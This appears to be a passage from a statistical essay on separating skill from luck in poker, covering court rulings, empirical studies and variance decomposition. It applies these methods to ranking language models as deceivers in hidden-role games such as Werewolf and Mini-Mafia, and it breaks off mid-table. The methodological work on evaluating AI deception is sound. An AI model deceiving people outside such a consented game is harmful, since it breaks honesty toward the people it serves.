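The appeal judges reversed Weinstein's ruling without rejecting Heeb's evidence or Weinstein's finding about skill. The law firm Hinckley Allen pointed out that a Minnesota court cited Weinstein's opinion in a blackjack case within a month of the reversal.

### How state courts have ruled

Pennsylvania's courts also use the predominance test, but the state's Superior Court reached the opposite conclusion about poker in *Com. v. Dent* (Freedberg, 2010). Diane Dent and Walter Watkins faced charges over Texas Hold'em games in a garage, with bets of $1 or $2. The trial court dismissed the case because it found that skill predominated, but the Superior Court reversed that decision. Freedberg, writing for the court, accepted that skill can determine who wins at poker but held that chance predominates, because players are "still subject to defeat at the turn of the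 cards". A dissenting judge objected that the prosecution had offered no evidence that chance predominates. Its only witness was a state trooper, who mostly described how the games worked.

Freedberg relied partly on *Joker Club v. Hardin*, a 2007 case from North Carolina. The club's lawyer had argued that a weekend golfer might beat Tiger Woods on one hole by luck but not over 18 holes, and that poker was the same. The judges called the analogy false because golfers all face the same challenge, while poker players receive different cards. That difference shows where the luck in poker comes from, but not how much of it remains after many hands, over which each player will get both good and poor cards.

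In *Poker*, a 2012 legal commentary, Dondero identified a more basic problem with this reasoning. In any game that mixes skill and chance, the better player will sometimes lose by chance. If that possibility were decisive, every such game would count as a game of chance, and the predominance test would become the any chance test.

Writing for the South Carolina Supreme Court in *Town of Mount Pleasant v. Chimento*, Pleicones (2012) concluded that the offence depends on the bet, not on the ratio of skill to chance. Robert Chimento and four others had played Texas Hold'em in a rented house in Mount Pleasant, where players bought in for between $5 and $20. A municipal judge accepted expert evidence that it was a game of skill but convicted them anyway. Another court overturned the convictions, and the Supreme Court reinstated them. The law, which dates from 1802, lets people play chess, billiards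 and a few other games in the places it covers, but only if nobody bets on them.

More recent rulings on gaming machines have reached the same conclusion. SC Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that a South Carolina magistrate watched the lead designer of the game Dragon's Ascent demonstrate how to win. The magistrate found that skill predominated but, citing the Chimento case, still ruled the machine illegal because people used it for gambling.

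In June 2026, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered "skill games", which look like slot machines but include an element of skill. Lower courts had held that neither the state's gaming law nor its criminal code covered them. *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices* (Wecht, 2026) overturned those decisions. The skill element made no legal difference because the legislature had expanded its definition of a slot machine in 2017 to include machines on which skill is the predominant factor. Caruso, Meyer and White (2026), in *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.’s gambling law*, put the number of machines in the state at about 70,000. The court barred enforcement for 120 days, giving lawmakers time to decide whether to regulate the machines.

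### Choosing the unit of play

When courts weigh skill against chance, the answer depends on whether they consider a single hand or a longer stretch of play. According to *Better Good Than Lucky*, they usually consider a single hand. The North Carolina judges did so even though every witness appeared to agree that the best players would come out ahead over a long game.

A short calculation shows why this choice matters so much. Suppose one player gains an average of d per hand over another, and the result of each hand varies around that average with a standard deviation of s (the square root of the variance). After n independent hands, the better player's expected lead is nd. The typical effect of luck is only s√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The ratio of the two is

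nd / (s√n) = √n × d/s.

This ratio reaches 1 at n = (s/d)², where the lead equals one standard error. After that point, the edge is larger than luck. Any lasting edge, however small, eventually outweighs luck, but halving the edge makes the required n four times as large.

Heeb's results allow an estimate of (s/d)² for his players. If total winnings follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the better player is ahead 90% of the time when the expected lead is 1.28 standard errors. Heeb's simulations reached 90% at 881 hands, so s/d is √881/1.28, or about 23. His figures for 95% and 99% give almost the same answer. In a single hand, luck is about 23 times as large as the better player's edge. The two become equal after (s/d)² hands, which is about 530, or nearly 18 hours at a live table.

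The table below shows skill's share for different lengths of play, calculated with Heeb's formula. The percentages for 1 and 150 hands are estimates based on the ratio of 23, and the single-hand estimate is rough. The other percentages in the third column are Heeb's own.

| Hands | Time at a live table | More skilled player ahead | Skill's share (2P − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | about 52% | about 4% |
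| 150 | 5 hours | about 70% | about 40% |
| 240 | 8 hours | 76% | 52% |
| 881 | 29 hours | 90% | 80% |
| 2,871 | 96 hours | 99% | 98% |

Skill's share rises from about 4% to 98% across the rows, even though the players and rules stay the same. DeRosa was right about one hand, and Heeb about a long session. Weinstein's conclusion was also a closer call than it sounds. One witness testified that he usually stayed at DiCristina's club for four or five hours, which is at most about 150 hands. By Heeb's formula, chance predominated in an evening of that length, but the witness went twice a week, and skill would predominate over two evenings combined.

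Heeb argued that poker is a game of skill on every hand, and that the number of hands only affects how easily someone can prove it. This is correct if the question is whether skill affects results at all, because whether d is zero doesn't depend on the number of hands. But the predominance test is about whether skill outweighs chance, and under Heeb's own formula the answer changes with the number of hands.

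The share of skill also depends on who is playing. When Heeb compared the top 10% of players with the bottom 30%, 88% of the better players were ahead after 240 hands, which raises S from 52% to 76%. Between two equally good players, S would be zero after any number of hands, even if both were world-class.

Dondero worried that judges could arbitrarily set the long run at 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hands. He preferred to use the smallest unit of play in which a player stakes something and can win a prize by chance. In a cash game, that is one hand. In a tournament, players can't exchange their chips for money, so by the same logic the unit would be the whole tournament. This rule is less arbitrary, but it means that poker could be a game of chance in one format and a game of skill in the other.

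Claims about models need a fixed unit for the same reason. "A deceives better than B" could be a prediction about the next game, where luck matters most. It could also mean that A's long-run win rate as the deceiver is higher by at least δ. In that case, the number of games affects how well the results can support the claim, not whether the claim is true.

Suppose A's true win rate as a lone werewolf is 60% and B's is 50%. If each plays one game, A does better 30% of the time, B does better 20% of the time, and they tie half the time. The difference between their results has an average of d = 0.10 and a standard deviation of s = √(0.24 + 0.25) = 0.70. After 49 games each, A's edge therefore equals one standard error, and B would still be level or ahead nearly one time in five.

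## How poker studies measured skill

Heeb's testimony in the DiCristina case was one of several attempts to measure how much skill poker takes. Other researchers have checked whether the same people keep winning, taught strategy to some players but not others, and compared ordinary players with a perfect one. Each method has a counterpart for language models in hidden-role games.

### Do past winners keep winning?

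In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones. If players who have done well before tend to do well again, something other than luck is affecting their results.

Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, looked for this pattern at the 2010 World Series of Poker, a series of 57 tournaments with entry fees from $1,000 to $50,000. Complete lists of entrants were available for the first time that year, so the analysis could include people who won nothing. They classed 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled, using only information from before the series, such as magazine rankings and prize money from 2009. These players made an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost an average of 15.6%.

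A few huge prizes have a large effect on these averages. About 90% of the entrants in a typical tournament win nothing, and the biggest tournament, the Main Event, took in 36% of all the entry money. Without it, the skilled players' return falls to 9.8%, while the rest lose 13.8%. Levitt and Miles call the overall gap highly significant, but a rough calculation from their published standard deviations gives it a standard error of about 23 percentage points. The 46-point gap is therefore only about two standard errors, and the gap without the Main Event is slightly less than two.

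Counting finishes instead of dollars reduces the influence of the big prizes. The skilled players were 12% more likely than the average entrant to win any money, and 19% more likely to reach the final table. Levitt and Miles also paired skilled players with other players in the same tournament, and the skilled player finished ahead 54.9% of the time. They could only compare pairs in which at least one player won a prize. By Heeb's formula, a 54.9% win rate puts skill's share at about 10%. Levitt and Miles point out that the win rate is similar in baseball, which nobody doubts takes skill. Teams that reached the playoffs one year won 55.7% of their games the next year against teams that had not.

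The 311 supposedly skilled entrants who had won a World Series event before 2010 lost 14.3%, almost as much as ordinary players. Some may have won many years earlier, and a single tournament win also takes a lot of luck, so it's a weak sign of skill. For the same reason, coming top in one small tournament is weak evidence of a model's skill. To copy the study's design, researchers could name the models they expect to be the best deceivers before any games are played, then check whether those models win more often in that role.

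In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) had far more data, with 456 million results from a year of online no-limit Texas Hold'em, each for one player in one hand. They measured performance in big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100). A player who wins $20 over 400 hands with a $2 big blind has a win rate of 2.5 bb/100. They added the rake back to each player's winnings because it depends on the website, not the game.

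They sorted the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months into deciles by win rate. Over the next six months, the top decile won an average of 5.1 bb/100 across all its hands, while the bottom decile lost 5.9.

Individual players were much less predictable. The rank correlation between players' results in the two periods was only 0.10. Players from the top decile finished there again 13.6% of the time, where chance would give 10%, but finished in the bottom decile 12.3% of the time. The ranking method caused this, because people who play few hands or play wildly tend to have extreme results, good or bad.

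Potter van Loon and his co-authors therefore ranked the players again by win rate divided by its standard error. Of the new top decile, 20.7% stayed at the top and only 5.4% fell to the bottom. A leaderboard of models has the same problem if some have played many more games than others, because a model with ten games is more likely to come first or last than an equally good model with 200.

Small budgets could also make results persist without any difference in skill. A player with a small budget has to stop after a losing streak, so no later hands dilute the losses. If the budget is small in both periods, the player looks consistently bad. To rule this out, Potter van Loon and colleagues compared each player's results in the first 1,000 hands with those in the next 1,000, and did the same with 5,000 and 10,000. Earlier results still predicted later ones, although results in the first 10,000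 hands accounted for only 2.5% of the variance in the next 10,000.

That figure understates the role of skill, because luck affects both sets of hands and hides real differences between players. After a correction for this noise, an advantage in the first set carried over almost fully to the second, which suggests that the players' relative skill barely changed. Pooling the players into 100 groups by past performance also reduced the noise, because a typical group had about two million hands in the first period. Past win rates then explained 66.7% of the variance in later ones, up from 2.2% for individuals. It takes much less evidence to show that the top group is better than the bottom group than to show that one player is better than another.

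To find out when skill outweighs chance, they used the same 75% threshold as Heeb. They simulated contests by drawing hands at random from the later records of players who had ranked in the best and worst 1%. The better group was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours at a single online table. The best decile needed 6,512 hands to reach the same threshold against the worst decile, because the gap in win rate was about half as large (10 bb/100 instead of 21).

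Heeb's figure was only 240 hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues believe it was too low because he measured players' style and winnings over the same hands. A player who is dealt good cards will bet more aggressively, which Heeb's index may count as skill, and will also win more. Potter van Loon and colleagues' own figure may be too high, since the two groups in their simulations had rarely played each other. Strong players facing weak ones directly should pull ahead sooner.

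### Split-half tests for deceivers

A split-half test compares two sets of games played by the same players. For a hidden-role leaderboard, researchers would randomly split each model's games as the deceiver into two halves, rank the models on one half, and check whether the order holds in the other. If it doesn't, the ranking is mostly luck, either because there are too few games or because the models are about equally good.

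In Ahn and colleagues' Among Us tournament, for example, each model played 96 games as the impostor. Suppose that the true win rates of such a set of models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each half contains 48 games per model, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of 7.2 points. The expected correlation between the halves is the variance due to real differences divided by the total variance:

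r = 10² / (10² + 7.2²) = 0.66.

The full ranking uses twice as many games as either half, so it is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, converts r into the reliability of the whole set, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences. The result is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.79, so about a fifth of the variance on the leaderboard would still come from luck.

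With only a dozen models, the result depends heavily on how the games are divided, so it is better to average over many random splits. Random splits also cannot reveal a bias that affects both halves. A model that faced weak villagers in most of its games will probably lead in both. Researchers could avoid this by ranking the deceivers on their games against half of the villager models, then on their games against the other half. If there are plenty of games, a low correlation between the two rankings would mean that the ranking depends on the opponents O.

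A high correlation would not establish that the models differ in deception, since skill at choosing night kills would persist too.

### Experiments with teaching and fixed cards

Records of past games don't establish why some players win more. Researchers can test this more directly with an experiment, because they decide how the groups differ. In a 2008 study by DeDonno and Detterman, summarised by Levitt and Miles, participants played hundreds of hands of Texas Hold'em, and only some of them were taught strategy. The players who were taught strategy outperformed the others.

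Levitt and Miles think this experiment is of limited use, because everyone already knows that it's possible to play poker badly. Someone who folds every hand is sure to lose money. It is less obvious how much skill separates people who already play for high stakes. This criticism is reasonable, but the experiment has an advantage over their own study, because the instruction probably caused the better results, whereas players who top the magazine rankings may differ from other entrants in many ways.

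The playbook experiment by He and colleagues has a similar design, and its results show that strategy matters in the werewolf role. But the experiment used only one model, so its results can't help rank models.

*Is Poker A Game of Skill or Luck?* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) describes an experiment in which a University of Bremen team came to the opposite conclusion about poker. The team recruited 300 players and seated them in groups of six, with three "experts" and three average players in each. Each group played 60 hands without knowing that the team had fixed the deals. At every table, one expert and one average player got better cards than normal, a second such pair got average cards, and the third got worse cards.

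The cards strongly affected how much money the players finished with, but the experts finished with no more than the average players. The experts lost less with bad cards but also won less with good ones. The team concluded that poker is mainly a game of chance.

In *Poker Is a Game of Skill*, the physicist Sean Carroll called the sample "laughably small", since 60 hands is only about two hours of live play. That is too few hands to judge one player, but the Bremen team compared 150 experts with 150 average players, so each group played 9,000 hands in total. If the experts had been as far ahead as the better half of Heeb's players, the expected gap between the groups would have been about four standard errors. Half of the players played with fixed bet sizes and half with no limit, and even within one version the expected gap would have been nearly three standard errors. The experiment was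 therefore large enough to detect an advantage of that size.

A more likely explanation is that the experts weren't very skilled. According to Neuroskeptic, the team classed players as experts if they scored above the median on a questionnaire about how often they played and how good they thought they were. People who are confident and play often may not be much better than anyone else.

Carroll's other objection was that a game with fixed deals isn't real poker. Part of the skill is knowing how likely each hand is, and that knowledge is misleading if one player keeps getting good cards. However, fixing the deals gives both groups the same mixture of luck. Assigning roles in advance is less of a problem in a hidden-role experiment, as long as the models keep no memory between games and so can't notice a pattern. The weak definition of an expert would be a bigger problem. Researchers who compare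 "strong" and "weak" deceivers need to base those labels on each model's earlier results as the deceiver, not on its size or reputation.

### The critical repetition frequency

Fiedler and Rock (2009), in *Quantifying Skill in Games*, tried to calculate the number of hands after which poker changes from a game mainly of chance to a game mainly of skill. They called this number the critical repetition frequency. The idea, as Fiedler and Oade (2011) put it in *The Role of Skill and Chance in Poker*, is that "skill adds up, chance cancels out". The same reasoning gave about 530 hands for Heeb's players.

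The figures in a later talk, Fiedler (2012), in *Die Geschicklichkeitskomponente beim Pokerspiel* ("The skill component in poker"), fit the formula

CRF = (λσ/E)².

Here E is the size of the player's expected gain or loss per hand, σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single hand, and λ is the number of standard errors that E must reach. For 51,761 online players in 2008, E was 0.635 and σ was 8.62, which gives 737 hands for λ = 2 and 1,658 for λ = 3.

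Fiedler describes the critical repetition frequency as the point at which the result is half luck and half skill, but with λ = 2, the expected result is twice the typical effect of luck. The two are equal at λ = 1, reached after only 184 hands. Raising λ from 1 to 3 multiplies the required number of hands by nine, and nothing about poker determines which value is right.

The result also depends heavily on the players in the sample. In Fiedler's data for 2009, with λ = 2, the threshold ranged from 591 hands in a small-stakes game with fixed bet sizes to 5,063 in a higher-stakes no-limit game. By this measure, poker counts as a game of skill sooner when people play worse. Fiedler and Oade explain that the typical player in the 2008 sample reached the threshold quickly because he was losing heavily, whereas someone winning 10 bb/100 would need about 30,000 hands.

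Fiedler and Rock acknowledged this, concluding that poker was a game of skill "but only for this sample". They used their measure both to apply the legal test and to criticise it. The University of Hamburg's *Skill in Poker*, a page about the project, adds that the gap between players changes as they learn and as beginners join, and that only a court or a legislature can decide how many hands is too many. In the 2012 talk, Fiedler estimated that an average player would take about 13 hours to reach the threshold but played for only 4.87 hours, and concluded that poker is therefore a game of chance for most people.

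A method from baseball depends less on a single player's edge because it uses the spread of ability across a whole league. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) quotes the analyst Phil Birnbaum's explanation. Over a 162-game season, teams' win rates have a standard deviation of 0.070. If every team had an even chance in every game, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.25/162), or 0.039. Since variances add, the standard deviation of the teams' true ability is √(0.070² − 0.039²), or 0.058. Luck and ability then contribute equally to the spread in win rates after 0.25/0.058², or about 74, games.

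Both calculations work for deceivers. The critical repetition frequency is the number of games after which a player's edge over random voting can be distinguished from luck. For a lone werewolf in a five-player game with a true win rate of 60%, against a chance baseline of 53.3%, it is 54 games with λ = 1 and 216 with λ = 2. The baseball method is more useful for a leaderboard, which compares models with each other. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, luck and ability contribute equally to the differences in their results after 25 games each. If the standard deviation is 5 points, this takes 100 games each.

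### Comparing a beginner with a perfect player

All the methods so far depend on who is playing. Borm and van der Genugten (1996) wanted a measure that would describe the game itself, so that regulators in countries such as the Netherlands and Austria could rank casino games by skill. *On a Measure of Skills for Games with Chance Elements* illustrates their measure with versions of poker.

The method compares three imaginary players, whom Dreef (2005) calls the beginner, the optimal player and the fictive player. The beginner knows the rules but little else. The optimal player uses the best possible strategy. The fictive player also knows in advance how every chance event will turn out, such as which cards will come next. The gap between the beginner's and the optimal player's expected winnings is the learning effect, and the gap between the optimal and the fictive player's is the chance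 effect. The skill level is then

learning effect / (learning effect + chance effect).

The result is 0 for roulette, where there is nothing useful to learn, and 1 for chess, where nothing is random once play starts.

A simple dice game shows how the measure works. A player rolls a die and can either keep the number or roll once more and keep the second number. A beginner who always keeps the first roll averages 3.5. The best strategy is to roll again after a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 4.25. A fictive player who knows both rolls in advance takes the higher one and averages 4.47. The learning effect is 0.75 and the chance effect is 0.22, so the skill level is 0.77.

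If the beginner rolls again after a 1, however, the beginner's average rises to 3.92 and the skill level falls to 0.60. So the skill level measured for the same game still depends partly on how badly the beginner is assumed to play.

Potter van Loon and colleagues raise the more practical problem that nobody can accurately apply the measure to no-limit Texas Hold'em, because the game has an almost endless number of possible situations and good play depends on what the players believe about each other's beliefs. The measure does work for simpler games. *Measuring Skill in More-Person Games with Applications to Poker* adapted it for more than two players and classified Straight Poker, a simplified version of poker, as a game of skill.

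The original measure also worked poorly for games with hidden choices but no random events, such as rock-paper-scissors. The fictive player has no chance events to foresee, so the chance effect is zero and the game counts as pure skill. But if both players choose at random, the result is pure luck. *A new relative skill measure for games with chance elements* (Dreef, Borm and van der Genugten, 2004) changed the definition so that such games no longer automatically count as games of skill. A measure for hidden-role games needs a similar change, because much of the luck in them comes from other players' unpredictable votes and words, not from the deal.

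For a werewolf, researchers could approximate two of the three players. The beginner could be a weak model given only the rules. The fictive player could be a strong model that is also told who the seer and the doctor are, so that its night kills never depend on a lucky guess. The optimal player is harder to approximate, because nobody knows the best strategy for a typical game of Werewolf. Researchers would have to use the best current model instead, and the skill level would change with each better model.

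The measure would make less sense for villagers. A fictive villager would know every role from the start, so the advantage of knowing who the werewolves are would count as part of the chance effect. But identifying the werewolves from what people say is the main skill a villager needs.

### The spread of ratings

The more a game depends on skill rather than luck, the more often its best players should beat its worst. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, economists at Heidelberg, used this idea to compare chess, poker and skat (a German card game for three players) on a single scale. They gave each player an Elo rating, a score that goes up or down after each game and is used to predict who will win the next one.

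*Skat and Poker* (2020) summarises Heidelberg University economists' results from more than four million online games. The standard deviation of players' ratings was over 170 in chess but at most 30 in poker and skat. To model a game of half skill and half luck, the economists replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, which reduced the standard deviation to 45. Poker and skat were below this benchmark, so the economists classed both as mainly luck. But a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75% chance of winning more of about 100 games.

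In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, Lambrecht (2020) applied the same method to two-player tournaments on PokerStars. How far a rating moves after each match depends on a constant, k. Lambrecht chose k separately for each version of poker to make the ratings predict the results as accurately as possible. The table shows the spread among players with at least 25 matches. In the "hyper-turbo" versions, players start with a third as many chips and have less time to decide. In Omaha, each player has four private cards instead of two.

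| Version and entry fee | Standard deviation of ratings | Player one standard deviation better wins | 99th-percentile player beats 1st-percentile player | Matches for that player to have a 75% chance of winning most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Hold'em, regular, $3.50 | 22.9 | 53.3% | 66.9% | 5 |
| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo, $3.50 | 5.4 | 50.8% | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo, $60 | 4.8 | 50.7% | 54.1% | 67 |
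| Omaha, regular, $3.50 | 28.6 | 54.1% | 68.8% | 3 |
| Omaha, hyper-turbo, $3.50 | 6.7 | 51.0% | 55.4% | 39 |

The largest differences are between regular and hyper-turbo games. Players have fewer chips in hyper-turbo games and often bet everything before seeing any shared cards, so they make fewer decisions and luck counts for more. Hidden-role games may be similar. A small Werewolf game that ends after two votes gives a deceiver few chances to mislead anyone, so it probably separates models less well than a longer game.

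The spread of ratings also depends on who is playing. Lambrecht suggests that players in higher-stakes games, such as the $60 games, are more experienced and therefore closer in skill. A chess tournament open only to grandmasters would also have a narrow spread, even though chess is a game of skill.

The benchmark of 45 is also lower than the win rates imply. In chess, a player with a 170-point advantage wins about 73% of the time. If coin tosses decided half the games, the same player would win about 61%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 80. The benchmark is probably lower because the best value of k is small when results are noisy, so ratings move slowly and many players stay close to where they started. The method therefore probably understates the real differences between players in any game with a lot of luck. But the coin-toss version of chess has the same problem, so the comparison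 with poker is still reasonable if the players in both have played a similar number of games.

Researchers could create the same kind of benchmark for deceivers by replacing half the results with random ones. They would need to draw these at the game's chance baseline instead of tossing a fair coin. They would also have to choose models of similar general ability, since mixing very large and very small ones would produce a wide spread in almost any game.

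### Hands that end without a showdown

*Statistical Analysis of Texas Hold'Em* (Hope, Mizelle and McCulloch, 2009), a widely cited study for the software firm Cigital, took a different approach and counted how 103 million PokerStars hands ended. In 75.7% of them, everyone but the winner folded, so nobody had to show any cards. The other 24.3% ended in a showdown, in which the remaining players compare cards. The player who could have made the best hand won only 50.3% of these showdowns, because in the rest someone with equal or better cards had already folded. The best cards therefore won a showdown in only about 12% of all hands.

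The report concludes that players' decisions largely determine the results. The study had a conflict of interest, because Rational Entertainment Enterprises both supplied the PokerStars data and paid for the work. Hope and colleagues checked more than half a million of the hands against six players' own records and found no discrepancies, but there is a problem with the interpretation of the data.

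A decision can settle a hand without being skilful. Suppose two people play poker by tossing a coin in each of the four betting rounds, and one of them folds whenever it lands heads. Only one hand in 16 reaches a showdown, so decisions settle 94% of the hands, but neither player has any skill. Real players think before they fold, but their decisions depend partly on their cards, which are a matter of luck. Even if all players were equally good, so that skill gave nobody an advantage, most hands could still end without a showdown.

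The proportion of showdowns also varies with the betting rules. At the lowest stakes in the study, 55.6% of hands with fixed bet sizes reached a showdown, compared with 26.1% of no-limit hands. Lambrecht's ratings had a spread of 55.8 in a fixed-limit version and 22.9 in the regular no-limit one, although the fixed-limit figure comes from fewer than 40 players. If anything, this suggests that fixed-limit poker takes more skill, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fewer showdowns meant more skill. Hope and colleagues state that they did not measure the effect of luck.

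Vote statistics in hidden-role games can mislead in the same way. In a five-player game with one werewolf, four of the five players are innocent, so random voting would remove an innocent player in 80% of first votes. A report that gives the 80% figure without this baseline could make the werewolves seem very persuasive.

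## Splitting the variance of game results

Researchers can measure how much of a result was luck by splitting the variance of the results into parts and matching each part to a source, such as the cards, the players or the seating. Counting how hands or votes end doesn't reveal this. The variance calculation also gives the reliability of a leaderboard.

### Luck and the law of total variance

The luck in a single game is its result minus the average result the same models would get if they replayed the game an unlimited number of times. If a werewolf wins 60% of the replays, a win (scored as 1) includes 0.4 of good luck and a loss (scored as 0) includes 0.6 of bad luck, and these cancel out over many games.

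What counts as luck depends on what stays fixed in a replay. If a werewolf meets the same villagers every time, their strength is a fixed condition, not luck. If each replay draws new villagers from a pool, meeting weak ones is luck. Specifying the opponents O in a claim settles which case applies.

Now suppose that several models have played a large number of games. Let Y be the result of one game, m the long-run average of the model that played it, and μ the average over all games. Then

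Y − μ = (Y − m) + (m − μ).

Here Y − m is the luck in that game, and m − μ is the model's advantage over the average. Squaring both sides gives

(Y − μ)² = (Y − m)² + (m − μ)² + 2(Y − m)(m − μ).

The next step is to average over all the games. The last term disappears, because m − μ is the same in every game that a given model plays, while that model's luck averages zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

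V(Y) = E[V(Y | model)] + V[E(Y | model)].

V is the variance, E is the average, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the total variance is the average variance within each model's results plus the variance between the models' averages.

Suppose one model wins 60% of its games, another wins 40%, and each plays half the games. The overall win rate is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Each model's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between models is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each model's results is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Luck therefore accounts for 96% of the variance of a single game, even though one model is clearly better.

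The same derivation splits the variance when the games are grouped by something other than model, such as deck, seat or opponent.

### Splitting the result of a poker hand

*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) applies this law to any game with a finite tree of possible moves. It treats chance as an extra player whose moves are the cards or dice. Suppose one player fixes a complete plan before the game, with a move for every situation that might arise. Averaging over everything the other players might do gives the plan's expected result. The variance of these expected results across plans is the part of the total variance that comes from that player alone. For chance, a plan is one order of the deck, so its expected result is the average profit from playing the same deck order many times.

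Their main formula calculates this component for a player i:

V[E(Y | plan of i)] = Σᵤ [ Σₐ π(a|u) q(u,a)² − v(u)² ] × η₋ᵢ(u) × η(u).

The outer sum runs over every situation u in which the player has to act. The player chooses action a there with probability π(a|u). The average result is q(u,a) after that action and v(u) over all actions. The expression in square brackets is therefore the variance that the choice creates. η(u) is the probability that the game reaches u, and η₋ᵢ(u) is the probability that everyone else makes the moves that lead there.

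For example, in a simple game, an opponent folds half the time, and the result is 0. Otherwise a card decides, with even odds, whether the player wins or loses 1. The total variance is ½, because the result is 0 in half the games and ±1 in the rest. The card has a variance of 1 when it matters, and both probabilities in the formula are ½, so its component is ¼. The opponent's decision has a component of zero, because the player's average result is 0 whether the opponent folds or not. The remaining ¼ comes from the interaction between the two, since the card matters only when the opponent stays in.

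The tree for no-limit poker is far too large for this calculation, so Cloud and Laber estimated the cards' component from about 150,000 hands against DeepStack, a poker AI. Thirty-three people, all self-described professionals, played about 45,000 of the hands, and a computer program played the others. Cloud and Laber trained a neural network to predict a player's profit from the player's identity and all the cards. When a hand ended early, they filled in the missing cards at random from the rest of the deck. Their estimate of the cards' component is the variance of the network's predictions.

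For most players, the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand. Among players with at least 1,000 hands, the range was 0.2% to 2.4%. The cards explained 48.5% for one player, but over only 76 hands. That player's variance from the cards was similar to other players', but their total variance was far smaller, probably because the sample had no very large pots.

These estimates could be too low if the network misses some effects of the cards, or too high if it fits noise. An effect also looks smaller as a share of the variance than as a share of the typical swing in results. If the cards explain 1% of the variance, the typical swing due to the cards is a tenth of the typical total swing, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

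### Random results without cards or dice

Cloud and Laber argue that a figure of 1% for the cards does not refute the government's claim, made at DiCristina's trial, that chance mostly decides a single hand of poker. They give two reasons why the cards' component does not measure how much luck a game involves.

One reason is that it leaves out the players' own randomness. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, so its chance component is zero. But if both players choose at random, a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely, and winning shows no skill.

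The other reason is that the component covers only the average effect of chance, not its interaction with the players' choices. Suppose a machine picks rock, paper or scissors at random, and a person playing against it also picks at random. Whatever the machine picks, the person's average result is zero, so the formula gives chance a component of zero. From the person's point of view, however, the machine's random pick decides the result. The total variance in this game is ⅔, and all of it comes from the interaction between the two picks.

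Poker is similar, because the same deck can produce a small win, a large win or a loss, depending on who bets and who folds. According to Cloud and Laber, a low figure for the cards means only that the deck seldom favours one player by much, on average, compared with how much results vary. They suggest that a court could conclude that a game is clearly mostly chance if chance alone explained more than half of the variance, but a low figure would prove nothing. A low figure also doesn't limit how much luck a researcher can remove from poker results. AIVAT, a correction that poker researchers use, can remove far more than 2% of the variance because it evaluates cards and choices in the situations where they arose.

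Randomness and skill are hardest to separate in bluffing. A strong poker player may bluff at exactly the rate that leaves an opponent no better off calling than folding. Finding that rate takes skill, but whether a particular bluff works then depends on both players' random choices. The same is true of a werewolf that falsely claims to be the seer in some games and stays quiet in others. Under the replay definition, the long-run win rate includes the benefit of choosing a good bluffing rate, and the result of any one bluff is luck. The definition treats randomness that serves no strategy, such as a language model's random choice of words, in the same way.

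Cloud and Laber also propose a three-way split for when the players have known skill ratings:

- *Skill* is the variance in expected results that the ratings explain.
- *Chance* is the further variance that the cards or dice explain between players with given ratings.
- *The rest* includes the players' random choices and any pattern in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

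They illustrate it with an invented game. Each player picks a number, which stands for skill, and also plays rock, paper or scissors. The higher number wins, but winning at rock-paper-scissors adds a bonus. In some games a coin toss decides the winner instead. The table applies their formulas to a version in which the numbers are 1 and 2 and both players pick at random.

| Version of the game | Skill | Chance | The rest |
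|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no coin toss | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No bonus, coin toss decides half the games | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Bonus of 2, no coin toss | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Bonus of 2, coin toss decides half the games | 2% | 56% | 42% |

When a coin toss decides half the games, skill accounts for only 17% of the variance in the version with no bonus. The main reason is that halving a player's expected advantage divides its variance by four. Coin tosses also add variance because they never end in a draw. Skill can therefore decide half the games but explain much less than half the variance. Heeb's S measures the share of contests that skill decides. If results record only who finishes ahead, skill's share of the variance is S². After 240 hands, S was 52% for Heeb's players, so skill explained only 27% of the variance. For skill to explain half, the better player would have to be ahead about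 85% of the time.

The three-way split needs accurate ratings, and Cloud and Laber leave open how to account for rating errors. They also assume that players meet at random, but many real games match people of similar skill, which would make skill look less important.

### Sources of variance in a hidden-role game

A hidden-role game has more sources of variance than a hand of poker between two players. The result of one game, from the deceiver's side, is roughly

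overall average + deceiver + detectors + (deceiver × detectors) + teammates + seat + name + speaking order + leftover randomness.

Each term except leftover randomness is the number of points by which that source raises or lowers the chance of winning. Leftover randomness is the gap between that chance and the actual result. If a tournament assigns the models, seats and names independently, the variances of the terms add up to the total variance. Education researchers developed this kind of analysis, known as generalizability theory, to separate people's ability from differences between the raters who mark them.

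The "deceiver × detectors" interaction covers cases where a deceiver does better or worse against particular opponents than its overall strength and theirs would predict. If deceiver A is good at fooling one model and deceiver B is good at fooling another, a single score for each deceiver can't capture this.

The best data for estimating these terms come from *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), which introduces Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a random villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then discuss for two rounds, in random order, and vote. The detective knows who the mafioso is, so the result depends mostly on whether the remaining villager believes the detective or the mafioso. Ten models played 14,000 games.

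In one part of the experiment, each of the ten models played the mafioso against the same five opponents, with 100 games per pairing. A single model filled both opposing roles. Costa and Vicente published the number of wins for each pairing, which is enough to separate the effects of the deceiver, the opponents and their interaction. Names and speaking order were random, and their effects were estimated from the full set of 14,000 games.

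| Source | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Share of the variance of one game |
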